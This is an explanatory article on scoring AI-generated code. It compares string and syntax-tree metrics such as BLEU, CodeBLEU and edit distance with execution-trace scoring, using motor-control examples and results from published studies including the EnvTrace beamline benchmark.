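# Scoring AI-generated code by its effects: execution traces compared with string and syntax-tree metrics

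## Scoring a program by its text or by what it does

A *scorer* is a program that judges whether a piece of generated code is correct and returns a verdict or a number. Some scorers compare the code with a *reference solution*, a program people have accepted as correct for the task. Others run the code and check what it does. The choice between them matters most for agents, which are language models that act through software. Their code moves laboratory instruments, edits databases and calls online services, so a wrong program can do damage before anybody reads it.

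### One instruction, three programs

Take the instruction "move the motor to +10". The motor stands at 0, and the reference solution is one line (the commands here are invented):

```
motor.move_to(+10)
```

One model writes something longer, which looks up the motor's position and moves it by the difference:

```
start = motor.position()
motor.move_by(10 - start)
```

Another model writes a near copy of the reference:

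```
motor.move_to(-10)
```

The near copy differs from the reference in one character out of 18, while turning the reference into the longer rewrite takes at least 32 character edits. A scorer that counts edits therefore ranks the near copy far ahead. But when the programs run, the reference and the rewrite both leave the motor at +10, while the near copy moves it the wrong way, to −10. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this same sign error as its example of a bug that a text comparison can miss.

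A *syntactic metric* scores code by its text or structure, without running it. "Structure" usually means the *abstract syntax tree* (AST), the tree a parser builds from code, with a node for each loop, call, operator and value. Comparing trees doesn't help in the motor example, because the reference and the near copy have trees of the same shape, with a plus in one where the other has a minus, while the rewrite adds an assignment, a second call and a subtraction.

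Turning a similarity score into a verdict requires choosing a cut-off. The scorer makes a *false pass* if it accepts code that did not do the task, such as the near copy, and a *false failure* if it rejects code that did, such as the rewrite. No cut-off gets both programs right, because any cut-off low enough to accept the rewrite also accepts the near copy.

The same thing happens with ordinary functions. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, start from a function that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. Changing one "not equal" to "equal" gives a version with a surface similarity of 0.99 (the average of a character-edit score and a tree score) and a functional similarity of 0.00 (the share of test inputs on which the outputs agree). A compact rewrite of the original scores 0.48 for surface and 1.00 for function. The 0.00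 cannot hold for every input, because the original and the altered version both return False for "abc", the altered one because it compares the middle letter with itself. Even so, surface similarity ranks the altered version above the rewrite that matches the original on every test input.

### Unit tests and pass@k

The standard way to score code by running it is the *unit test*, which gives a program a fixed input and compares its output with the expected output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

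A language model can produce different code each time it gets the same prompt, so one attempt says little about it. The usual summary is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues took the measure from Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, and gave it a better estimator. Draw n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then

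$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. If two of five attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Pass@k suits a setting where failures do no harm and tests can identify a successful attempt. It is a poor fit for a program that controls a motor, because a failed attempt can cause damage. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k, the probability that *all* k attempts succeed. For the same five attempts, pass^2 is only 0.1. On the benchmark's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but the chance that all eight attempts succeeded was about 25%.

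### Code that changes a lasting state

A function that checks for palindromes is easy to test because it returns True or False and leaves nothing behind that could affect the next call. An agent's code, however, changes *state*, the values held by everything a program can change, such as files, database rows or motor positions, and those values are still there for the next command. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment that lowers an account balance, which then determines whether the next transaction goes through.

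Return values are a poor guide to code like this. A motor command may return nothing at all, or return the same "done" for +10 and −10. What a scorer needs is a record of effects. A *state change* is one recorded update: what changed, its new value and the time. An *execution trace* is the time-ordered list of state changes that a program causes when it runs. (Some researchers use the same term for the values of a program's internal variables, which is a different record.) Suppose the instruction grows to "move the motor to +10 and take an image". A correct program might leave this trace:

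```
(motor,    +10,       2.1 s)
(detector, exposing,  2.2 s)
(detector, idle,      3.2 s)
```

If the two commands are swapped, the detector fires before the motor moves. The motor still ends at +10 and there is still one image on disk, so a *final-state check*, which covers only the state left when the run ends, may well accept this program, depending on what the software stores with the image. But the image shows the wrong part of the sample. Timing errors can be just as hard to notice. If the sample is supposed to be at 200°C, an image taken two minutes too early is scientifically useless, even though its position and exposure are right.

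Some benchmarks for agents also compare text and so miss the effects of running it. Zeng and colleagues describe benchmarks that check only whether a model turned a question about New York's weather into the right function name with the right city, without executing the call. This is a reasonable test of one isolated call, but it doesn't measure how that call would have affected later ones.

Scorers that judge code by its effects mostly run it against a *simulator*, software that stands in for the real system and responds to the same commands, because running untrusted code on the real equipment can be risky.

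### Why no scorer is perfect

One mathematical obstacle is that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any computation P that uses no motor, and give the checker two programs, one that moves the motor to +10 and one that runs P first and then moves the motor to +10. These behave alike exactly when P finishes, so the checker could decide whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

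This is a statement about programs in general, and plenty of short motor scripts are simple enough to settle by inspection. It is also lopsided. As Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, point out, a single input on which two programs differ is enough to show that they are not equivalent. Agreement never gives that kind of certainty, because a run shows behaviour only for the starting states somebody tried. Consider one more answer to the original instruction:

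```
motor.move_by(10)
```

If the motor starts at 0, this program leaves exactly the same trace as a correct one, but if it starts at 3, it ends up at 13 instead of 10. The mistake is realistic, since van der Vleuten and colleagues found open-source models mixing up relative and absolute moves in code for a real instrument.

Allamanis and Yin, of Google DeepMind, measured how often faulty programs pass a fixed set of tests. They gave a language model a generated program and the reference and had it search for inputs on which the two differ. Of the programs that had passed a benchmark's unit tests, 24% differed from the reference on some input, or 18.7% after correction for errors in filtering out differences that did not matter. HumanEval+, which extends HumanEval with roughly 764 test cases per problem according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), substantially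 lowers the rate of false passes. The search by Allamanis and Yin compares the values that test calls return, so it can miss side effects unless someone adds checks for them, and this gap matters for agents.

The filtering step also points to a problem that more testing can't remove, which is that a task may have more than one right answer. If a task asks for the positions of certain items in a list and doesn't specify an order, then [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both right, and a scorer that requires the reference's order will produce a false failure. Instructions to instruments often leave such gaps. For example, they may not specify whether the sample should stay at the last position after a scan or return to the first. The reference solution does one of these, but a program that does the other may be just as good. Even a perfect test of equivalence would therefore measure whether the code matches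 the reference, which is slightly different from whether it did what the user wanted.

### From translation scores to simulated environments

Researchers first scored generated code with BLEU, a metric from 2002 that rates a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human translation. They also used exact match, which accepts only a verbatim copy of the reference. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) objected that BLEU ignores the syntax and logic of code and that exact match is too strict, and they added syntax trees and the flow of data between variables to the score. The next year, Chen and colleagues made the more basic objection that too many different programs do the same job for any comparison with one reference to work. From about then, unit tests became the usual measure. As agents began to act on databases and websites, researchers moved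 from checking a function's output to checking the state of a simulated environment. In *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal, and they wrote each task so that only one final database is correct. Benchmarks from 2026 still do much the same, including *EVA-Bench* for voice agents and *When Interfaces Speak* for agents that build their own user interfaces.

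Researchers still use the older metrics because a text comparison needs no test cases or simulator. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers between 2021 and 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations. However, the survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in research on code generation. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for training code models, uses pass@1 as its main measure and CodeBLEU only as a smooth signal of whether training is stable. A newer option is to have another language model read the code and judge it, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists as the latest step after pass@k. Such a judge can also comment on readability and efficiency, but if it only reads the code, it has no record of what the code does.

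### EnvTrace

EnvTrace, which van der Vleuten and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York published in November 2025, compares whole traces instead of end states. It is set at a synchrotron, a machine that keeps a beam of high-energy electrons circulating so that they give off intense light, including X-rays. A beamline is one of the research stations around the ring. *Beamline*, a page from the British synchrotron Diamond, lists its parts: a front end that takes light from the ring, a room of optics that selects and focuses it, a room where X-rays meet the sample, and a cabin from which scientists control the experiment. The control software operates devices by writing to process variables, which *Process Variables*, a manual page from the British neutron source ISIS, defines as named pieces of information that software can read, monitor or change. Each entry in an EnvTrace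 trace therefore records a process variable's name, its new value and a timestamp. The project grew out of *VISION* (2024), an assistant that turns spoken or typed requests into code at one of Brookhaven's beamlines, and whose developers had first tried scoring that code by text. The EnvTrace task set has 116 simple tasks, which take one or a few lines, and 20 complex ones with loops. One simple task is to shift a thin film sideways by 5.8 and align it. One complex task is to measure a sample at twelve points on a grid, from 0 to 0.3 mm across in steps of 0.15 and from 0 to 0.6 mm vertically in steps of 0.2. Two scientists wrote the reference solutions with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the team ran every solution in the simulator to catch bugs. Because the requests are often ambiguous, most tasks have two to four references, and a model's code gets the score from whichever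 one it matches best.

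## How string and syntax-tree metrics are computed

EnvTrace (van der Vleuten et al.) reports exact match, edit distance and CodeBLEU alongside its new trace scores for the same programs. These three metrics, along with BLEU, which CodeBLEU contains, and the newer embedding scores, are the text-based metrics that appear most often in published evaluations of generated code.

A small example will serve for all of them. The instruction is "visit 0, 10 and 20", and the reference solution is

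```
for x in range(0, 30, 10):
    motor.move_to(x)
```

where `range(0, 30, 10)` counts from 0 in steps of 10 and stops before 30. One model writes an equivalent program with a different kind of loop and a different variable name:

```
p = 0
while p < 30:
    motor.move_to(p)
    p += 10
```

Another model copies the reference but gets one number wrong:

```
for x in range(0, 30, 20):
    motor.move_to(x)
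```

The rewrite sends the motor to the same three positions. The near copy skips position 10 but raises no error and finishes at 20 like the other two, so it would pass even a final-state check.

### Exact match and edit distance

Exact match gives 1 to a verbatim copy of the reference and 0 to anything else, so both programs get 0. Its average over a benchmark is the share of tasks on which the model reproduced a reference. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) treats it as a lower bound, since any program that scores 1 on exact match also gets the top score on every other metric.

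Exact match accepts only verbatim copies of the reference, so it produces no false passes if the reference is correct. It does produce many false failures, because a added comment, a renamed variable or a default setting written out in full is enough to break the match. On EnvTrace's thin-film task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both reference commands correctly but added a line before them naming the sample. Exact match rejects that program, although its state changes fully matched the reference's when it was run.

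Edit distance gives partial credit. The usual version, *Levenshtein distance*, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of text a and the first j characters of text b. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\,\},$$

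where the bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they agree. The last cell holds the answer. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. Some researchers report this distance, as the EnvTrace team does, and others report 1 minus it as a similarity, as Naik does, so it's worth checking which direction is good before comparing two tables.

The reference has 47 characters, counting spaces and the line break. The near copy needs one replacement, so its distance is 1/47, or 0.02. The rewrite has 52 characters. The conversion with the fewest edits keeps everything from the colon to the bracket after `move_to`. Turning `for x in range(0, 30, 10)` into the rewrite's first line and `while p < 30` takes 19 edits, changing the last `x` to `p` takes one, and adding the final line, with its line break and indentation, takes 12. The total is 32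 edits, so the distance is 32/52, or 0.62.

String edit distance weights every character equally, so a wrong digit in a motor position counts as much as a stray space. Renaming `x` to `horizontal_position` in the reference adds 38 edits but doesn't change how the program runs. Edit distance can also be computed on syntax trees. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) describes a version that counts changes to nodes and the links between them, and *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* tests such a measure in several programming languages. Tree edit distance ignores spacing but still counts edits when a program uses a different kind of loop.

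### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues designed BLEU as a quick substitute for human evaluation of translations, which could take months. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n neighbouring words or, in code, *tokens* (names, numbers and symbols). For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the precision, pₙ, which is the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference.

Two corrections stop cheap tricks. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the nonsense output "the the the the the the the" would have a precision of 7/7, because every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore gives credit for a word only as often as the reference contains it, which brings the precision down to 2/7. The other trick is to write very little, since a two-word output can easily have perfect precision. A *brevity penalty* (BP) lowers the score when the output's length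 c is less than the reference's length r:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c<r.\end{cases}$$

Not counting line breaks and indentation, the reference and the near copy have 18 tokens each and the rewrite has 17. (Tools split code differently, so some may give slightly different numbers.) In the near copy, the wrong 20 prevents one single token, two runs of two, three runs of three and four runs of four from matching the reference. The rewrite shares nine single tokens with the reference, and all its longer matches lie within `: motor . move_to (`.

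| Length of run | Near copy | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17/18 | 9/17 |
| 2 | 15/17 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 13/16 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 11/15 | 2/14 |

For the near copy, the four fractions multiply to 0.497. The fourth root of that is 0.84, which is the BLEU score because there is no brevity penalty. For the rewrite, the product is 0.0038 and its fourth root is 0.248. The rewrite is one token short, so this is multiplied by a brevity penalty of 0.94, giving a BLEU score of 0.23.

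Papineni and colleagues gave warnings about BLEU that matter for short instrument scripts. They expected it to agree with human judges only on average over a large set of texts, and said that scores for single sentences would often be off. They also noted that the formula penalizes a text harshly when any of the four precisions is zero, which they thought would be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. Zero precisions are common in one-line programs. If the reference is `sam.align()` and a model writes `sam.aligned()`, no run of three tokens matches, so BLEU is 0 even though four of the five tokens are right. Scores also depend on the number of references. The same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, so raw scores are hard to compare between a task with two accepted solutions and a task with four.

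Variable names can also determine which program scores higher. *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (2021) compares two attempts at code for reading a file. The worse attempt scored 25.11 out of 100 and the better one 19.07, because the worse one happened to use the reference's names. A variant called CrystalBLEU ignores the most frequent n-grams, which nearly all programs share, but it still counts only exact token matches.

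### CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues kept BLEU as one part of CodeBLEU and added three others:

$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The keyword-weighted part compares only single tokens and gives the language's reserved words, such as `for` and `while`, five times the weight of other tokens. The near copy has two keywords and 16 other tokens, for a total weight of 26, of which 25 matches, so it scores 0.96. The rewrite's only keyword, `while`, does not appear in the reference. The rewrite scores 9/21, or 0.40 after the brevity penalty.

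The AST part counts subtrees, where a subtree is a node with everything below it. The score is the fraction of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated code. Ren and colleagues say they drop the tree's leaves because leaves hold names, which do not matter to structure. Dropping the leaves also removes the literal values.

Microsoft's released code does something slightly different. It uses a parser called Tree-sitter and compares subtrees in their printed form. As Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing* explains, the parser makes a node for every comma and bracket but separates these from the *named* nodes, which have names of their own in the grammar. A copy of the parser's guide, Lively Kernel's *Creating Parsers*, shows that the printed form contains only named nodes, and that a number in it appears just as `(number)`. So the type of a leaf survives, but its value does not. For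 the reference, the tree looks like this:

```
module
  for_statement
    identifier
    call
      identifier
      argument_list
        integer  integer  integer
    block
      expression_statement
        call
          attribute
            identifier  identifier
          argument_list
            identifier
```

Nine of these nodes have children, so there are nine subtrees to match. The near copy changes 10 to 20, but both are integers, so its tree is identical and it scores 9/9. The rewrite contains only the four subtrees that make up the call to `move_to`, so it scores 4/9, or 0.44. The comparison ignores signs as well as values, because the Python grammar treats plus and minus as unnamed symbols. In the released code, the earlier sign error, −10 for +10, therefore does not lower the AST score.

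An AST score can also stay the same when the order of commands changes. In the earlier imaging example, `motor.move_to(10)` and `detector.expose(1)` have the same shape, a method call with one integer, so a program that swaps them still gets a full AST score. Its BLEU score is 0.83, because only the few n-grams that cross the line break fail to match.

Ren and colleagues' formula counts a repeated subtree only as many times as it occurs in both programs, but Microsoft's released code checks only whether each reference subtree occurs in the generated program. One loop in the generated program can therefore match three identical loops in the reference. The code also removes comments using Java's rules for every language, which can leave Python comments in the tree.

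The remaining part, data flow, is meant to catch errors that leave the tree unchanged. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return `y` but returns `x`, which scores 95.47 for BLEU and 100 for the AST match. To tell the two versions apart, they draw a graph of where each variable's value comes from. They rename the variables in order of appearance, so that the original names don't affect the score, and calculate the share of the reference's links that also occur in the generated code. If only the loop variable counts, the reference in the motor example has two links. One records that the variable gets its value from no other variable, and the other that the call uses that value. Both links occur in the near copy and in the rewrite, so both programs score 1. That score is right for the rewrite but too high for the near copy, whose wrong number doesn't change any of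 the links.

Ren and colleagues weight each part at 0.25 in their worked examples, and Microsoft's code has the same default. They also tried seven combinations of weights and recommended the last, α = β = 0.1 and γ = δ = 0.4, because it agreed best overall with programmers' ratings. The EnvTrace team uses this version, called "comb-7".

| Score | Near copy (wrong) | Rewrite (right) |
|---|---|---|
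| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised edit distance (lower is closer) | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Keyword-weighted BLEU | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| AST match | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Data-flow match | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| CodeBLEU, comb-7 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Comb-7 narrows the gap between the two programs. But it also brings the wrong program closer to a perfect score, because 80% of the weight is now on parts that a wrong number doesn't affect. These weights are an awkward choice for code whose main risk is a wrong motor position.

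CodeBLEU does better with plain renaming. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, only a local variable's name differs, and the syntax-tree and data-flow parts both score 100. The two BLEU parts still penalise the new name, which brings the total down to 88.04 by their calculation, while they say a human expert would give 100. *ReCode* (2022) applied various harmless edits to programs and measured the syntax-tree and data-flow parts separately. Most edits kept both above 0.9, but switching between `for` and `while` or adding code that never runs lowered them, since such edits add conditions, loops and variables. In a similar test in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), renaming variables left the data-flow score at 0.99 and the syntax-tree score at 1.00 in one measurement and 0.93 in another.

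*CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows the same reversal with the real metrics. Its reference is a standard bubble sort, which orders a list by swapping neighbours. One candidate differs only in using `=` where the comparison needs `>`, and it scores 0.961 for BLEU and 0.884 for CodeBLEU. The other sorts the list correctly but uses different names and adds a flag for stopping early, and it scores 0.204 and 0.265. The broken version isn't valid Python, so parsing it would have exposed the mistake. The motor program with 20 in place of 10 is harder to catch because it parses and runs.

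### Embedding scores

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, a vector, with which a neural network represents a piece of text. Texts that the network treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, use this to compare programs whose tokens differ. A model trained on code reads each program together with the instruction and produces a vector for every token, which depends on the tokens around it. The metric then discards the instruction and the punctuation, keeps arithmetic operators, and measures the cosine similarity between each token of the reference, yᵢ, and each token of the generated program, ŷⱼ. Each token counts only with its best match:

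$$P=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(y_i,\hat y_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(y_i,\hat y_j).$$

P falls when the generated program contains code unlike anything in the reference, and R falls when it omits code that the reference contains. The final score is either F₁ = 2PR/(P + R) or F₃ = 10PR/(9P + R), which gives more weight to omissions.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate CodeBERTScore's advantage over BLEU with a Java function that finds the position of an item in a list. One candidate reports only whether the item is there, and the other finds the position with a different kind of loop. CodeBERTScore ranks the second candidate, which is correct, above the first, and BLEU does the reverse. CodeBERTScore can also match two variables with different names if they play the same role in their programs.

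Because the metric averages over tokens, a small error again has little effect on the score. With punctuation removed, the near copy has ten tokens. If the vector for 20 has a similarity of 0.9 to the vector for 10, and the other nine tokens match perfectly, P is 0.99. *CodeScore-R* (2024) describes a similar case where the decisive token is a minus sign. CodeBERTScore gives the sign no extra weight, so the score is too high. Naik found that embedding scores are high in general, so 0.8 may be an ordinary score.

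CodeScore uses a language model that Dong and colleagues trained to predict what share of a task's tests a program would pass, and whether it would run at all. Unlike BLEU, it is trained on a measure of correctness, but its score is still a prediction made without running the code.

### Where text comparison is the better tool

Even with a simulator, someone has to write the tests and install each program's dependencies before generated code can be run, and each program needs computing time for every test. Generated code can also delete files or do worse, so it has to run in isolation. Text comparison avoids all of this. *Can NMT Understand Me?* (2022) lists the practical advantages of automatic text metrics as reproducibility, easy tuning and saved time. Reproducibility matters in instrument work, where small delays in a simulator can change a timing score from one run to the next. Edit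 distance gives the same number every time, and CodeBERTScore should too, as long as the model and its settings stay fixed.

Text metrics also work on code that cannot run. A coding assistant may suggest only the first line of a loop, which is useful to a programmer but has no effects to record. Edit distance, BLEU and CodeBERTScore can score such a fragment. CodeBLEU is harder to apply because it needs code that parses. EnvTrace omitted it for the 116 simple tasks because the snippets were too short for stable syntax-tree and data-flow scores.

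A program that fails its tests may still save work if a person can fix it in a few keystrokes, and normalised edit distance is a reasonable estimate of that effort. By this standard, the near copy's distance of 0.02 is right, because changing one digit repairs the program.

A user may also care how a program reaches its result. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of 1,000 data-science problems built from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Test cases check a program's outputs, and some problems also have "surface-form constraints", which require the program to contain or avoid certain keywords or library calls. About 19% of all the problems and 36% of those for the numerical library NumPy have such a constraint.

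In one problem, the task is to remove the diagonal entries from a sparse matrix, a format that saves memory by storing only the non-zero values. Converting the matrix to the ordinary format and back would work, but the user wants to avoid that. The tests check the result's type, its values and how many values it stores. A separate check rejects any program whose syntax tree contains `.toarray()`, `.todense()` or one of two similar operations. In another problem, the task is to draw random samples from a particular distribution. Correct programs give different numbers each time, so a statistical test compares the samples with the reference's. The syntax-tree check bans `for` and `while` here, because a loop would be slow where the library can do the work in one call. Because the check searches the tree rather than the raw text, the word "for" in a comment doesn't trigger it.

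Lai and colleagues use syntax much more narrowly than CodeBLEU does. They check one feature that the task demands and let the rest of the program vary. The same approach would suit an instruction to use a beamline's own alignment routine instead of moving the motors directly, since two programs might leave similar traces when only one followed the instruction. Checking form isn't enough on its own, because a required call may sit in a branch that never runs, or run with the wrong values, and a ban on loops may reject a program whose only loop is harmless.

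In a manual review of 2,800 programs by OpenAI's Codex, a code model of the time, Lai and colleagues found that the two kinds of check worked well together. Of the programs that passed, 1.8% were wrong, and of those that failed, 0.5% were right. The paper doesn't report how much of this accuracy is due to the form constraints, and the problems average only 1.6 test cases each. *DSCodeBench* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises DS-1000 for loosely defined tasks and for too little variety in its test inputs, which would make it easier for a wrong program to pass.

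## How often text-based scores and behaviour disagree

It is easy to invent a motor program that a text-based metric scores wrongly. Since 2020, researchers have been measuring how often this happens with code that language models actually write. Their results look contradictory unless two questions are kept separate. The first is whether a metric ranks models correctly when averaged over many tasks, which matters to someone choosing between models. The second is whether it scores a single program correctly, which matters to someone about to run a script on an instrument. A metric can do well on the first and poorly on the second because errors on individual programs partly cancel out in an average.

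Most of the studies report a correlation, which is 1 if two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

### Ranking models

Ren and colleagues, who designed CodeBLEU, published the first evidence for it in 2020. They had ten programmers rate the output of several systems from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. CodeBLEU's correlations with the ratings were 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979, and BLEU's were 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923.

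These near-perfect correlations can be reproduced from a single average per system, and there were only four systems for each of the first two tasks and three for the last. With three points, two unrelated measures would reach a correlation at least as strong as 0.979, positive or negative, about one time in eight. On bug fixing, exact match had an even higher correlation than CodeBLEU, at 0.999. The study therefore suggests that CodeBLEU can rank a few systems of clearly different quality. It contains no evidence about single programs, and it compared the scores with programmers' opinions of the code, not with the results of running it.

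In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) asked how far apart two models' scores must be before programmers agree about which model is better. Their main dataset, CoNaLa, has 472 short Python tasks taken from Stack Overflow. Developers graded the output of five models from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Five models make only ten pairs, so the team also built artificial models by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's outputs with better or worse ones, which gave them more than 3,000 pairs. The table below shows how often three metrics disagreed with the graders. The third metric, ChrF, compares runs of characters instead of tokens.

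| Difference between the two models' scores (0–100 scale) | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points, statistically significant | 2.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| No statistically significant difference | 85.5% | 80.9% | 64.7% |

The low rates in the first row are a little misleading because most pairs that close together are in the last row, where the metric showed no real difference but the graders usually found one.

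Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend a difference of at least five points on this dataset before anyone calls one model better. That is about right for ChrF. BLEU, however, was still wrong about 12% of the pairs that were five to ten points apart, so it needs something nearer ten. On a second dataset, in which models write Python classes for cards from the game Hearthstone, the recommended difference is two points, yet BLEU disagreed with the graders on about a quarter of the pairs above that. (Only two real models were available for it, so every artificial one was a mixture of those two.)

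Among the real models tested on CoNaLa, Codex got a BLEU score of 33.0 and the best older model got 33.1, but graders gave them 59.9 and 40.1 out of 100. CodeBLEU did separate these two, but it put the older model only 3.3 points above the weakest model (34.3 against 31.0), while the graders' scores for them were 40.1 and 8.7.

A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with whether the code works. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2023) tuned prompts on a Java dataset whose reference solutions had been stripped of comments and used standard names such as `arg0` and `loc0`. Telling ChatGPT to format its code the same way raised CodeBLEU from 25.05 to 36.00 on a sample of 100 tasks. Most of the instructions concerned names and comments, yet the gain was more than twice the five-point threshold.

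With Liu and colleagues' best prompts, ChatGPT reached a CodeBLEU of 50.18 for writing Java from a description and 48.80 for translating C# into Java. Three of the researchers checked 100 outputs from each task by hand. Only 31 of the programs written from descriptions did the same thing as the reference, compared with 59 of the translations. A CodeBLEU of about 50 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of correct behaviour, though this isn't strictly a ranking error because the tasks differ. Text metrics can also disagree with each other. On the first task, ChatGPT scored higher than an earlier model, CodeT5, on CodeBLEU (50.18 to 44.10) but far lower on BLEU (26.86 to 41.48).

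### The beamline comparison

All of these studies used ordinary functions and snippets. Van der Vleuten and colleagues made the fullest comparison for code that operates an instrument, scoring 31 models and model variants by text and by behaviour on the same tasks. Their behaviour score runs from 0 to 100 and depends mainly on the share of state changes that match the reference's, and less on timing and temperature. They also report a strict accuracy, the percentage of programs that pass every check. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence about the metrics than about what current models can do.

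On the 116 simple tasks, text-based scores predict behaviour fairly well. Edit distance has a correlation of −0.93 with the behaviour score over the 31 entries in the table (negative because a larger distance is worse). There are few ways to write a one-line command correctly, so a program that looks different from the reference is usually wrong.

Exact match also ranks the models in broadly the right order, but it understates some models' accuracy more than others'. Claude Sonnet 4 matched a reference word for word on 94.0% of the simple tasks and had a strict accuracy of 97.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on only 71.8%, with a strict accuracy of 92.2%, so at least 20 of every 100 Gemini programs did the task but failed the text comparison. The gap between the two models is 22 points on exact match but only 5 on strict accuracy.

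On the 20 complex tasks, the scores are much further apart. This table shows the scores for some of the models and for two beamline scientists, who wrote programs for the same requests and debugged them in the simulator.

| Author of the code | Behaviour score | Strict accuracy (%) | CodeBLEU | Edit distance (%, lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist 1 | 93.5 | 55.0 | 54.1 | 44.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning on) | 90.7 | 48.3 | 61.4 | 40.8 |
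| Grok-4 Fast | 90.3 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| Scientist 2 | 84.6 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 81.6 | 31.7 | 49.9 | 46.3 |
| Athene-v2 | 58.1 | 5.0 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 49.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 42.7 | 5.0 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 |

Grok-4 Fast, Athene-v2 and Qwen2.5-Coder score within half a point of each other on CodeBLEU, but their behaviour scores are 90.3, 58.1 and 42.7, respectively. Qwen2.5-Coder is level with Claude Sonnet 4 on edit distance. It also scores higher on CodeBLEU than both scientists, even though its programs almost never passed the strict check.

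The bottom row is also odd, because Phi-3.5 got nothing right but still scored 40.0 on CodeBLEU. Under the comb-7 weights, a program would get that score with full marks on either syntax trees or data flow and zero on everything else. This may be a quirk in how the software handles output it can't parse. Almost every model scores between 40 and 60, so the usable part of the scale is narrow.

Across all 31 entries in van der Vleuten and colleagues' table, the behaviour score has a correlation of 0.85 with CodeBLEU and −0.82 with edit distance, which doesn't quite support their description of a "lack of correlation" between behaviour and the text metrics. Much of the correlation comes from a few models that produced hardly any working code. Excluding the four with behaviour scores below 10 reduces the figures to 0.63 and −0.58. On the simple tasks, the same exclusion leaves the correlation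 for edit distance at −0.95. CodeBLEU can therefore separate very weak models from good ones even on code with loops, but it is much less useful for choosing among models that can do at least part of the job, which is the choice people usually face.

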